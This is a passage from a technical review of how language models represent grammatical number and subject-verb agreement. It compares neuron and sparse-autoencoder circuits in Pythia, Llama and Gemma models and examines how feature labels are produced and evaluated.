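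They think this matters because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate of h separately, which encourages the model to give a concept its own coordinate. Nothing comparable happens in the output. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one coordinate of h is active on plural nouns, and that the second matrix passes it on to four output coordinates with weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A circuit built from output coordinates then needs all four to carry the same information, and in a real model it may need thousands.

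The experiment used the four sentence structures from Marks and colleagues. For each structure, the researchers used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. When they ranked the units by integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of MLP outputs. The ratio was similar in Gemma-2-2B. MLP activations had more extreme scores, so a few top neurons made up more of the total effect. These neurons were spread across the model's layers, while the top output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

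At this point, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by ranking the neurons with a different method.

### How RelP scores a neuron

The method is relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues describe in *RelP*. It works like attribution patching but takes the gradient from a simplified version of the model that fixes some quantities at their values on the current sentence.

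| Part of the model | What it computes | RelP's simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The vector divided by its overall size | Holds the divisor constant |
| Activation function | x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | Holds σ(x) constant |
| Attention | A weighted sum over tokens | Holds the weights constant |
| Gated MLP | The product of two numbers for each neuron | Halves the gradient |

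For the activation function xσ(x), an input of x = 2 gives σ(x) = 0.88 and an output of 1.76. The slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives 2.18, which overestimates the output. Holding σ(x) constant at 0.88 makes the slope 0.88, and the estimate becomes 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which matches the output.

The last rule prevents double counting. In a gated MLP like Llama's, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. If these are 3x and 2x, their product at x = 1 is 6, but the gradient is 12 because changing x changes both factors. Halving the gradient gives the correct total, 6. Together, the rules keep the sum of the scores the same from layer to layer.

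Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with full activation patching on a task where the model must name the recipient of an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. On agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found SAE feature circuits about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in Arora and colleagues' experiments.

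RelP holds the attention weights constant, so its scores ignore a neuron's effect on which token the model attends to. It could therefore miss neurons that help the model attend to the subject. But the scores only select candidates. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so poor scores would have made the circuits look worse.

### About 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

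With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons (counting a neuron once for each token position where it matters) gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four structures. Circuits of SAE features from a public set for the same model did no better at the same size, even though they could include error nodes, which neuron circuits don't need because neurons have no reconstruction error. Neurons still outperformed MLP outputs when the researchers selected them using single sentences instead of minimal pairs.

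The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the circuit contains only MLP neurons and the tests leave attention running normally. The circuit is also more complicated than its small number of neurons suggests. When Arora and colleagues removed connections as well as neurons, they started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

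They also examined a circuit of 500 neurons for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". The top neurons at the subject and the preposition are mostly in the middle layers and respond to the grammatical number of nouns. Those at the last token are mostly in the late layers and respond to the grammatical number of verbs. One neuron in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs" and inflected Russian words.

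### Necessity and sufficiency

Neurons also make it easier to study training, because a model has the same neurons at every checkpoint and no crosscoder is needed to match them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M that started from different random values. Its main sentences have the form "The guard near the doctors", where the second noun is a distractor that can be singular or plural.

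They measured the model's preference by the agreement gap G, the log probability of the verb form that fits the original sentence minus that of the other form. For a set of components C,

necessity = (G_original − G_averaged) / G_original

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_other)

G_averaged is the gap after replacing C's activations with their averages, and G_swapped is the gap after replacing them with C's activations from the other sentence of the minimal pair. G_other is the model's gap on that other sentence. Sufficiency is the same kind of ratio as the strength that Solinsky and Pakhomov used. Unlike faithfulness, it is measured with the rest of the model working normally.

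### The circuit shrinks after the model learns agreement

The early checkpoints always preferred singular verbs. Yao and colleagues counted a minimal pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both sentences, so a model with a fixed preference scores zero. Through step 512, no model exceeded 2%. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B scored 99.0% and the median for the Pythia-410M models was 96.9%. Bayazit and colleagues found the same timing for Pythia-1B with different test sentences. By the end of training, Pythia-1B's score had fallen slightly to 94.8%, and all its errors involved distractors that differed in number from the subject.

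The mechanism kept changing after that. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues used RelP to rank the MLP neurons at the subject noun and estimated how many were needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also scored every attention head at the last token by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency values. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, where L15H7 means head 7 in layer 15.

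| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Most of the shrinking happened before step 18,000, and the number of neurons then rose somewhat. The later sets consist largely of the same neurons, and 18 of the 21 at step 18,000 are still in the final set. In eight of the ten Pythia-410M models, the number of neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The other two models had sudden increases in prediction loss during training, and their circuits grew again at those points. The leading attention head changed in six of the ten models.

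In Pythia-1B, the attention heads that passed on the neurons' information also changed during training. Yao and colleagues patched a neuron, then patched it again while preventing one head from passing on the change. The part of the effect that disappeared must have gone through that head. Early in training, most of the important neurons acted through head L15H7, but by the end most acted through L13H7.

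The new head also takes number information from the preposition. At the end of training, this information has about half the effect of what the head takes from the subject noun. At step 2,000 it had almost no effect. This resembles the two-hop route in Pythia-70M and fits the late preposition feature that Bayazit and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. Their method could not show that the feature carried number, but the experiment with L13H7 compares sentences that differ only in the subject's number, so the preposition's contribution there must depend on that number.

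### Eighteen neurons and one head in Pythia-1B

For the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit by hand. They took neurons with high RelP scores and a few that another method had identified, then removed three that made little difference. This left ten neurons at the subject noun, attention head L13H7, and eight neurons at the last token.

The unaltered model has an average agreement gap of 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct verb. Setting the circuit to its average activations reduces the gap to 0.76, or about 2 to 1, so the necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Giving the circuit its activations from the other sentence changes the gap to −2.29, or about 10 to 1 for the wrong verb. The gap on the other sentence is −3.48, so the sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96, or 83%. Using every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000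 times as many, raises necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%.

Yao and colleagues state that this circuit is only part of the agreement mechanism. L15H2 and neurons at the preposition also carry number. They left out the first MLP layer at the subject because averaging its activations damaged the model's predictions more generally, and they suspect the model first constructs the number information there. The circuit therefore explains one route from the noun to the verb, and they don't claim it is the smallest possible circuit.

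The circuit also works well on sentences that were not used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. It also handled relative clauses and new nouns and verbs. It did much worse when an adverb followed the distractor, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency fell to 42%. The neurons at the last token may work only immediately after a noun phrase.

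All ten neurons at the subject detect plurals. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. At the last token, some of the eight neurons respond to a singular subject and others to a plural one. Three promote the correct verb form, and the other five oppose it. Averaging out all five increased the agreement gap by 25%. Perhaps they keep the model from becoming overconfident, but the study doesn't test this.

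L13H7 outputs 256 numbers, but one learned direction accounted for essentially all of its effect on agreement. Changing the rest of the output had almost no effect.

### One direction for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B

An earlier study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024), used activation patching to trace agreement in Gemma 2B, a first-generation Gemma model, and found a similar direction. The most important head there is also called L13H7, but this is a coincidence, since the name gives only a layer and a head number and the two models differ in architecture and training.

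In both English and Spanish, this head writes the subject's number to the residual stream at the last token. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separate along the direction in which they vary most. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP reads this number information. Gemma's MLPs are gated like Llama's, and one of the two factors in each activation can have either sign, so a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Neuron 2069 activates positively after plural subjects, promoting "are" and "were", and negatively after singular subjects, promoting "is" and "has".

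Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction on sentences with plural subjects switched the model to singular verbs. In their example, "son" and "eran" replaced "es" and "era" among the most likely next words, while most of the others stayed the same. This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than finding that the same head is important in both languages, because it shows that the same direction controls verb number in both.

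They found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the original Spanish verb form but completely reversed it in only one of the two cases. The study covers one family of models and two related languages.

### A signed direction or a marked plural

The signed direction, with plural at one end and singular at the other, appears at the last token, where the model predicts a verb. It need not conflict with Solinsky and Pakhomov's evidence that models mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default, because that evidence concerns the noun itself.

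A one-sided signal at the noun can also produce a two-sided response at the verb. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the signal s is 0 for singular nouns and 3 for plural ones. One later neuron computes max(0, s − 1), which is 0 for singular and 2 for plural. Another computes max(0, 1.5 − s), which is 1.5 for singular and 0 for plural, so it responds to singular subjects even though their signal is 0. Subtracting the average signal, 1.5, changes the two values to −1.5 and 1.5, so whether number looks like a signed direction depends partly on where zero is set.

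SAEs could still make a signed direction look one-sided. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that an SAE without negative activations has to split a two-sided concept into two features or lose one side. Suppose plural nouns are at +1 on some direction and singular nouns at −1. An SAE could use one feature for each, with an activation of 1 on every noun. Or its constant vector b could supply the −1, and a single plural feature with activation 2 could move plural nouns to +1. If three quarters of nouns are singular, the average activation is 1 with two features and 0.5 with one, so a sparsity penalty favours the single plural feature, and an observer would see no singular feature.

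However, this solution works well only if most other words are also near −1, because b is the same for every token. In that case, it is reasonable to call singular nouns unmarked.

The plural neurons found by Yao and colleagues support a marked plural without relying on an SAE, since they activate about as much on singular nouns as on other words. This isn't conclusive either, because Pythia's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so near-zero activations on two kinds of word may mask a difference in how the neuron responds to them. It is more informative that none of the ten neurons at the subject detects singulars. The activation function would not prevent such neurons from existing, and the same study found neurons for singular subjects at the last token.

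The early preference for singular verbs is weaker evidence. The test verbs were "is", "was", "has" and their plural forms, and a model that had learned little more than word frequencies would probably choose the singular forms. A model can also represent number before using it to choose verbs, as He and colleagues found, so an early singular preference doesn't show how the model represents nouns.

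An SAE that allows negative activations would test this more directly. If singular nouns had clearly negative values on its number feature and other words were near zero, the one-sided features would be an artefact. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that such SAEs learned more consistent features than ordinary TopK SAEs but reconstructed the activations less accurately, in both a language model and a vision model.

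### What SAEs still offer

These studies show that researchers can find a small agreement circuit without an SAE. Neurons need no extra training and leave no error term. Arora and colleagues recommend including them as a baseline for any new SAE method, and the earlier comparison by Marks and colleagues shows why that baseline is needed.

Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. Some of Llama's neurons combine concepts with no obvious connection. One in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verb forms in German and nouns in Ukrainian. Another is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group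 and describe them.

SAEs may also reveal distinctions that a list of neurons doesn't. The ten neurons in Pythia-1B all have the description "plural", while the SAE features in Pythia-70M distinguish plural nouns for people from plural nouns for objects. The neurons may differ in similar ways, but Yao and colleagues report only their averages over many nouns.

SAEs also remain useful outside the MLP. Agreement depends on the residual stream and the outputs of attention, and neither has a nonlinear function that ties concepts to single coordinates. Yao and colleagues showed that labelled sentence pairs are enough to find a direction for number in these places, so an SAE is mainly useful for distinctions that nobody has labelled.

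## How grammatical features are named and how the names are checked

An SAE identifies its features only by number, so a label such as "plural nouns" is a researcher's hypothesis. Researchers can base the label on the texts that activate the feature, annotated sentences, the words the feature promotes, or the model's weights. These methods cover different parts of what a feature does, so they can produce different names for the same feature.

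### Labels from the most active examples

People wrote many of the labels described so far, including those of Marks and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues, by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly. This method produces a description but does not measure its accuracy. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples.

The list of top examples contains only places where the feature is active, so it cannot show what the feature misses. In an invented example, a text of 1,000 tokens contains 60 plural nouns, and a feature is active on 19 of them and on one other token. The list would omit the 41 plural nouns on which the feature is inactive.

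| Invented numbers | Plural nouns | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 19 | 1 |
| Feature inactive | 41 | 939 |

Precision, the share of the feature's active tokens that are plural nouns, is 19/20, or 0.95. Recall, the share of plural nouns on which the feature is active, is 19/60, or 0.32. Anyone who read only the 20 active tokens would confidently label the feature "plural nouns", even though it is active on less than a third of them. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the low recall, because the feature and the label agree on 958 of the 1,000 tokens, and a feature that was never active would still agree with the label on 940.

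Low recall may mean that the label is too broad. If 20 of the 60 plural nouns refer to people and the feature is active on 18 of those, the narrower label "plural nouns for people" has precision and recall of 0.90 each. Pythia-70M has a similar feature, we:108, which is strongest on nouns for people and organisations.

### Labels that language models write and score

Reading examples by hand is too slow for an SAE with many thousands of features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 read excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

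Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10.

Even high scores were unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted their explanations, and only half of the phrases that activated the neurons fitted the explanations. One neuron, labelled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities", was active on "themselves" in "They blamed themselves for the failure" but not on "herself" in "She prepared herself for the interview".

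(Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. In the invented example, the feature's activity is the prediction and the grammatical category is the outcome. Under their definitions its precision would be 0.32 and its recall 0.95.)

The scores were misleading because each came from only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron active only on regular plurals could be labelled "plural nouns". If 2% of excerpts contain an irregular plural such as "geese", the chance that five random excerpts include at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the random excerpts cannot show that the label is too broad.

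Current practice mostly follows Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each SAE feature, the open model Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked and wrote a label. A language model then used the label in two main tests. In detection, it picked out the excerpts where the feature was active. In fuzzing, it judged whether the right tokens were marked in each excerpt. Each test used 100 excerpts that activate the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 that don't. For an SAE on Gemma-2-9B, median accuracy was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 on both for random labels.

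A grammatical label can do well on one test and badly on the other. One Gemma-2-9B feature, whose label began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 for fuzzing but only 0.43 for detection, which is below chance. The scoring model accepted "is" when it was marked in "this is technically correct syntax", but failed to pick out that excerpt in the detection test. It also picked out excerpts that contained other linking verbs but did not activate the feature. The label described the right kind of token but not the contexts that activate the feature.

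The invented plural feature would show a similar gap between its fuzzing and detection scores. Suppose each excerpt has 32 tokens, plural nouns occur at random, and the scoring model applies the label "plural nouns" perfectly. In fuzzing, 95% of the correctly marked tokens are plural nouns, compared with only 4% of randomly marked inactive tokens, so accuracy is about 0.95. In detection, nearly all the active excerpts contain a plural noun, but so do 1 − (939/980)³², or about 75%, of the inactive ones, so accuracy is only about 0.6. A grammatical label with a high fuzzing score and a low detection score may be too broad.

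The choice of examples also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were more specific but missed many weaker ones. Andrylie and colleagues saw the same pattern in their language features. Predictions of activity based on the labels were correct 85% of the time but covered only 64% of the active cases.

Drawing examples from the whole range of activations usually helps, but it can produce grammatical labels for features unrelated to grammar. One feature in the study by Paulo and colleagues responded to descriptions of food. Given examples from across the range, the labelling model described tokens near prepositions, articles, and words for possession or quantity, and this label scored 0.54 for detection. A label based only on the examples with the strongest activations mentioned food and leftovers and scored 0.89. Almost any set of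 English sentences contains prepositions and articles, so a vague grammatical label may only mean that the model found no better pattern.

Later methods are meant to make the tests stricter or the labels more precise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and has two language models test each other's labels. Some of its negative examples are excerpts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. If the label is "plural subjects", for example, the similar feature might respond to plural objects, and excerpts that activate it would be a much harder test than random text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a model predict how strong the activation is, not just whether there is any. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judge to be wary of vague labels such as "important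 words".

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have a language model propose competing labels for a feature and write prompts to decide between them. They report that this works better than writing a label once. For a plural feature, such prompts could change a noun's number while keeping its role the same. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free descriptions with a structured notation. The resulting labels were about as accurate as free descriptions, but shorter and more consistent.

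A feature can also be inactive on texts very similar to its top examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by giving a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature and having it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features tested had automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

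When new texts failed to activate a feature, the texts themselves were not the cause. People who didn't know where each text came from judged that 79% of these texts were indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Sensitivity tests a feature rather than its label. If the feature's examples all contain plural nouns for people, the new texts will too, so the score can be high even though the label "plural nouns" is too broad. Tian and colleagues also left out features that were often inactive when they cut the excerpts to ten tokens on either side. This could exclude features for agreement across a long relative clause, because these need more context.

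### Labels from annotated sentences

A researcher can instead start with a grammatical concept and look for a feature that matches it. Jing and colleagues did this with sentences that do or don't contain a given phenomenon, and Bondielli and colleagues used a treebank that labels each word's part of speech. Annotation makes it easy to calculate recall, such as the share of plural nouns on which a feature is active, because it also marks the plural nouns on which the feature is inactive.

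The scores depend on how common the concept is in the test data. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature is active on 95% of plural nouns and 5% of other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 0.95. In ordinary text where 6% of tokens are plural nouns, precision is

(0.06 × 0.95) / (0.06 × 0.95 + 0.94 × 0.05) = 0.55

so nearly half of the feature's activity is on something else. Recall is 0.95 in both cases. Jing and colleagues used equal numbers of sentences with and without each phenomenon, so their near-perfect tracking scores don't show how often the features would be active elsewhere in ordinary text.

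Annotation also limits the search to categories linguists have marked. A standard treebank labels "workers" and "wires" as plural but doesn't separate people from objects. A search for the best match to "plural" could therefore reject we:108 for its low recall, even though the feature affects agreement in Pythia-70M.

### Labels from the tokens a feature promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for labelling a feature by its effect on the next token. The simpler method, VocabProj, normalises the feature's direction and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 short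 texts, and uses the tokens whose scores change most on average.

Two tests checked each label. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge saw the label and three sets of generated texts, one written with the feature amplified and two with random features amplified. The label passed if the judge picked the set written with the labelled feature amplified, which would happen one third of the time by chance.

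Labels based on the examples that most strongly activated a feature did better on the input test, while labels based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by margins of up to 15–30%. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels by hand for 100 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B. The labels from active examples and from VocabProj were similar for 41 features and described complementary aspects of another 23. For 23 more, the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept, and for the remaining 13 the two labels had no clear relation.

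Promoted tokens are a natural way to name the verb features in Pythia-70M. The direction of wu:2871 promotes "are", "have" and "seem", so the label "plural verbs" is easy to find. This method, VocabProj, works less well for a plural feature at the subject noun, because it skips the later layers and the attention that carries number to the verb. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers. TokenChange includes the later layers, but it averages over all positions, which dilutes an effect that occurs only where a verb is due. Both methods also struggle with features that no set of words expresses, such as the token-position features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention and, probably, features that mark the end of a clause.

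### Detecting a plural subject and promoting a plural verb

In "The keys to the cabinet", a feature that detects plural subjects is active at "keys", while a feature that promotes plural verbs has to act at "cabinet", just before the verb. The detector's top examples are plural nouns, but the promoter's may be all kinds of words that come before a plural verb, including singular nouns such as "cabinet". A reader might find no pattern in the promoter's examples. In "The keys", both features would be active on the same token, so short sentences can't be used to distinguish them.

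A feature's effect can also be unclear from the input that activates it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make the model capitalize the next word or help it count sentences. Similarly, a feature that activates on plural subjects could help the model choose a verb form, a later pronoun ("they"), or both.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They start with L, the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, calculated much as in VocabProj. If T is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active across many texts, then

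input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is the probability of the best-ranked token in L, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without the change.

In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. A layer 8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When it was strongly amplified, the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair"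 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was amplified by a suitable amount, the model produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

Both scores can underrate grammatical features. A feature that is active on "keys" and "lamps" and whose direction promotes "are" and "have" is a plural detector, but its input score is zero because the tokens that activate it don't overlap with the tokens it promotes. The output score could also underestimate a feature for plural verbs, since a plural verb is unlikely to follow "In my experience,".

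A low score for an input-based label can mean that the feature is better described by its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B that promotes words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. Its label scored only 0.6 for detection. They also scored labels by how well they predict the effect of an intervention, and across features these scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores.

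### Labels from the model's weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for a feature's meaning without running text through the model. To find the input tokens that should activate the feature, they multiply its SAE encoder weights by the model's embedding matrix. To find the tokens it should promote, they multiply its direction by the unembedding matrix, as in VocabProj.

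A feature counts as "semantic" if its tokens form a coherent group, meaning that the top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of the top 100 are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, an average of 24% of features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B promote coherent groups of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent groups of input tokens are common only in the early layers, while coherent groups of promoted tokens become more common with depth and occur for more than 50% of features in the last layer.

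A language model that labeled the groups without seeing their existing classification mostly agreed with it (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.83). Ablation also supported the link between features and the tokens they promote. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did.

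The spelling criterion measures how many letters must change to turn one word into another, so it favours variants of a single word, such as "trusted", "Trust" and "distrust". "Trust" and "trust" differ by one letter, while the plural nouns "lamps" and "wires" differ by four out of five. A feature for plural nouns in general would therefore tend to fail, as would one that promotes "are", "seem" and the French "sont". The 24–26% is the share of features tied to closely related tokens, so it gives little indication of how many features are grammatical.

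The weights can also reveal a feature's role in attention, which no list of tokens would show. Liu and Deng calculate how a feature changes what a token attends to in the next layer, and how strongly other tokens attend to that token. Ablation confirmed that many of the features they picked out this way have large effects on attention. A feature that marks a noun as the subject could work by making the position where the model predicts the verb attend to that noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for such a feature in Pythia-70M but didn't find one, and Liu and Deng didn't look for grammatical roles in particular.

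### What a sound label should state

A label should describe where the feature fires and include its precision on ordinary text. It should also describe where the feature fails to fire, which requires counting all the cases the label covers, including irregular plurals or long sentences where relevant. For a subject feature, plural objects would be the natural negative examples.

Finally, the label should state what changing the feature does, at which token and by how much. This part should also give the feature's normal activations, because forcing a feature on can have an effect that the model doesn't normally use, as with 4:mlp:961 in Pythia-70M.

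The invented feature's label, "plural nouns", could become: "This feature is active on 18 of 20 plural nouns for people and on two other tokens in a sample of 1,000. It is inactive on 39 of the 40 other plural nouns. Setting it to zero at a plural subject lowers the log odds of 'are' over 'is' from 3.0 to 2.2."

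## Why grammatical features are harder to interpret than word or topic features

In 2024, Anthropic described a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. A few of its top examples are enough to name it, because the bridge appears in all of them. A feature that tracks whether an earlier noun was singular or plural is harder to name, because its top examples have no such word or object in common. Whether grammatical features in general are harder to interpret than word or topic features depends on what counts as grammar.

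### Indirect evidence from label scores

A direct test would take grammatical, word and topic features from the same SAE, match them by how often they activate, and score their labels against equally difficult negative examples. Studies that do this are hard to find, so the claim that grammatical features are harder to interpret rests on indirect evidence. In Marks and colleagues' ratings for Pythia-70M, agreement features scored 19 points below features from the biography task, but the raters were not linguists.

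A much larger set of scores suggests the opposite. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, sampled more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and had a language model label each one. A judge then saw only the label and three excerpts, one each with low, medium and high activation, and ranked the excerpts by activation. The score is the share of rankings that were entirely correct, and guessing would score 1 in 6, or about 17%.

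Zhang and Wang compared the wording of high-scoring and low-scoring labels for "dominant" features, the quarter of each SAE's features that contribute most to its total activation. The high-scoring labels mentioned conjunctions more often than usual. One feature for commas between list items had a perfect score, and one for conjunctions, prepositions and modal verbs scored 0.9. The low-scoring labels often mentioned XML, a markup format for data files, and two of these scored 0.0 and 0.2. High-scoring labels for the least dominant features also tended to mention prepositions and conjunctions.

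These results show that labels for some kinds of grammar can predict activations very well. They don't compare grammar with topics, because XML markup isn't a topic, and the researchers sorted the labels by keyword only after scoring them. Commas and conjunctions are also the easiest kind of grammar to recognise.

Andrylie and colleagues found that label scores in Llama 3.2 1B tended to fall as a feature's entropy rose, and they concluded that more specific features are generally easier to interpret. This pattern would put general grammatical features at a disadvantage, since a plural feature that works in 15 languages has high entropy by their measure. But the correlation was only moderate, and they studied language-specific features, few of which are likely to represent grammatical concepts.

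### Surface grammar and abstract grammar

The evidence is less contradictory if one separates grammar visible on the token where a feature activates from grammar that depends on the rest of the sentence.

| What the feature responds to | What a reader sees on the active tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A word or topic | One word, or words about one subject | "woman"; the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Surface grammar | An ending, a punctuation mark or a word from a short list | "-ists"; commas in lists |
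| A category of many words | Words that may share neither spelling nor subject | plural nouns; past-tense verbs |
| Abstract grammar | Words whose relevant property depends on other words | subjects of embedded clauses; the number of an earlier noun |

Features for surface grammar are common and easy to name. Bayazit and colleagues found several for word endings in Pythia-1B, and Jing and colleagues found one for the "-er" of "teacher" in Llama-3.1-8B.

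Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that ordinary SAEs find too many features for local grammar, such as "The" at the start of a sentence or a full stop, and too few for topics. They attribute this to training that treats every token as a separate sample. In "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", the topic of plant biology applies to the whole sentence, while "plural noun" applies only to single words such as "plants". Training an SAE to reconstruct one token at a time does not reward it for representing the topic in the same way throughout the sentence.

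To test this, Bhalla and colleagues labelled each token in a set of exam questions by its part of speech, the question it came from and that question's subject area. In a two-dimensional map of activations for Pythia-160M, the features of a Matryoshka SAE grouped the tokens clearly by part of speech and hardly at all by subject area. Probes on Gemma-2-2B also recovered less information about subject area from ordinary SAEs than from the new type they propose.

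But part of speech is a weak test of grammar. Bondielli and colleagues could largely predict it from the word alone, so features that only track words would also produce a map grouped by part of speech. The argument shows that ordinary SAEs favour local information, including surface grammar, but not that they capture the subject of a clause or the number of a distant noun.

Average label scores don't show whether grammatical features are harder to interpret than topic features, either. Bhalla and colleagues report an average of 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B for their own SAE and for both ordinary types of SAE. Only a fifth of the features in their SAE are meant to represent topics and other general properties, so even if labels for those features scored 0.10 higher than the rest, the average would rise by just 0.02.

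For surface grammar, then, the claim in the heading is probably false. Abstract grammar and broad categories are different, for several reasons.

### The number of "keys" at the token "cabinet"

A feature that represents a plural subject may activate on later words that are not plural themselves. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, it may activate on "cabinet", and its other top examples may highlight words such as "park" and "near". A person would have to find the subject of each sentence to see what these examples have in common. The subject may be two words before the highlighted word in one example and ten words before it in another, and a short excerpt may leave it out.

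Researchers could name grammatical features such as the number trackers in Gemma-2-2B and 4:attn:429 in Pythia-70M because they were studying agreement and had minimal pairs in which only the subject's number changed. Someone who came across 4:attn:429 in a random sample of features would have no such help.

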